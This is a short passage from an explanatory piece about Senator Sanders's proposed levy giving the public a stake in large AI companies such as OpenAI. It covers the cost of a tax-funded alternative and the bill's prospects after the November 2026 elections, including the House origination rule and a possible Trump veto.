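OpenAI's need for cash was another, simpler reason for it to prefer shares. A tax to fund the same $5 payment to every resident would have taken $1.7 billion a year, or just over 6% of OpenAI's revenue at the second-quarter rate.

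### The bill after the November elections

Sanders's bill had not become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, but unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his.

The Democrats' victory makes new AI laws more likely, but it doesn't mean the party supports taking half of every large AI company. Sanders would also need an ally in the House of Representatives, because the levy is legally a tax and the Constitution requires tax bills to start there. Trump has praised the idea of a public stake, but his officials' talks were about voluntary gifts. If he vetoed a compulsory transfer, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.
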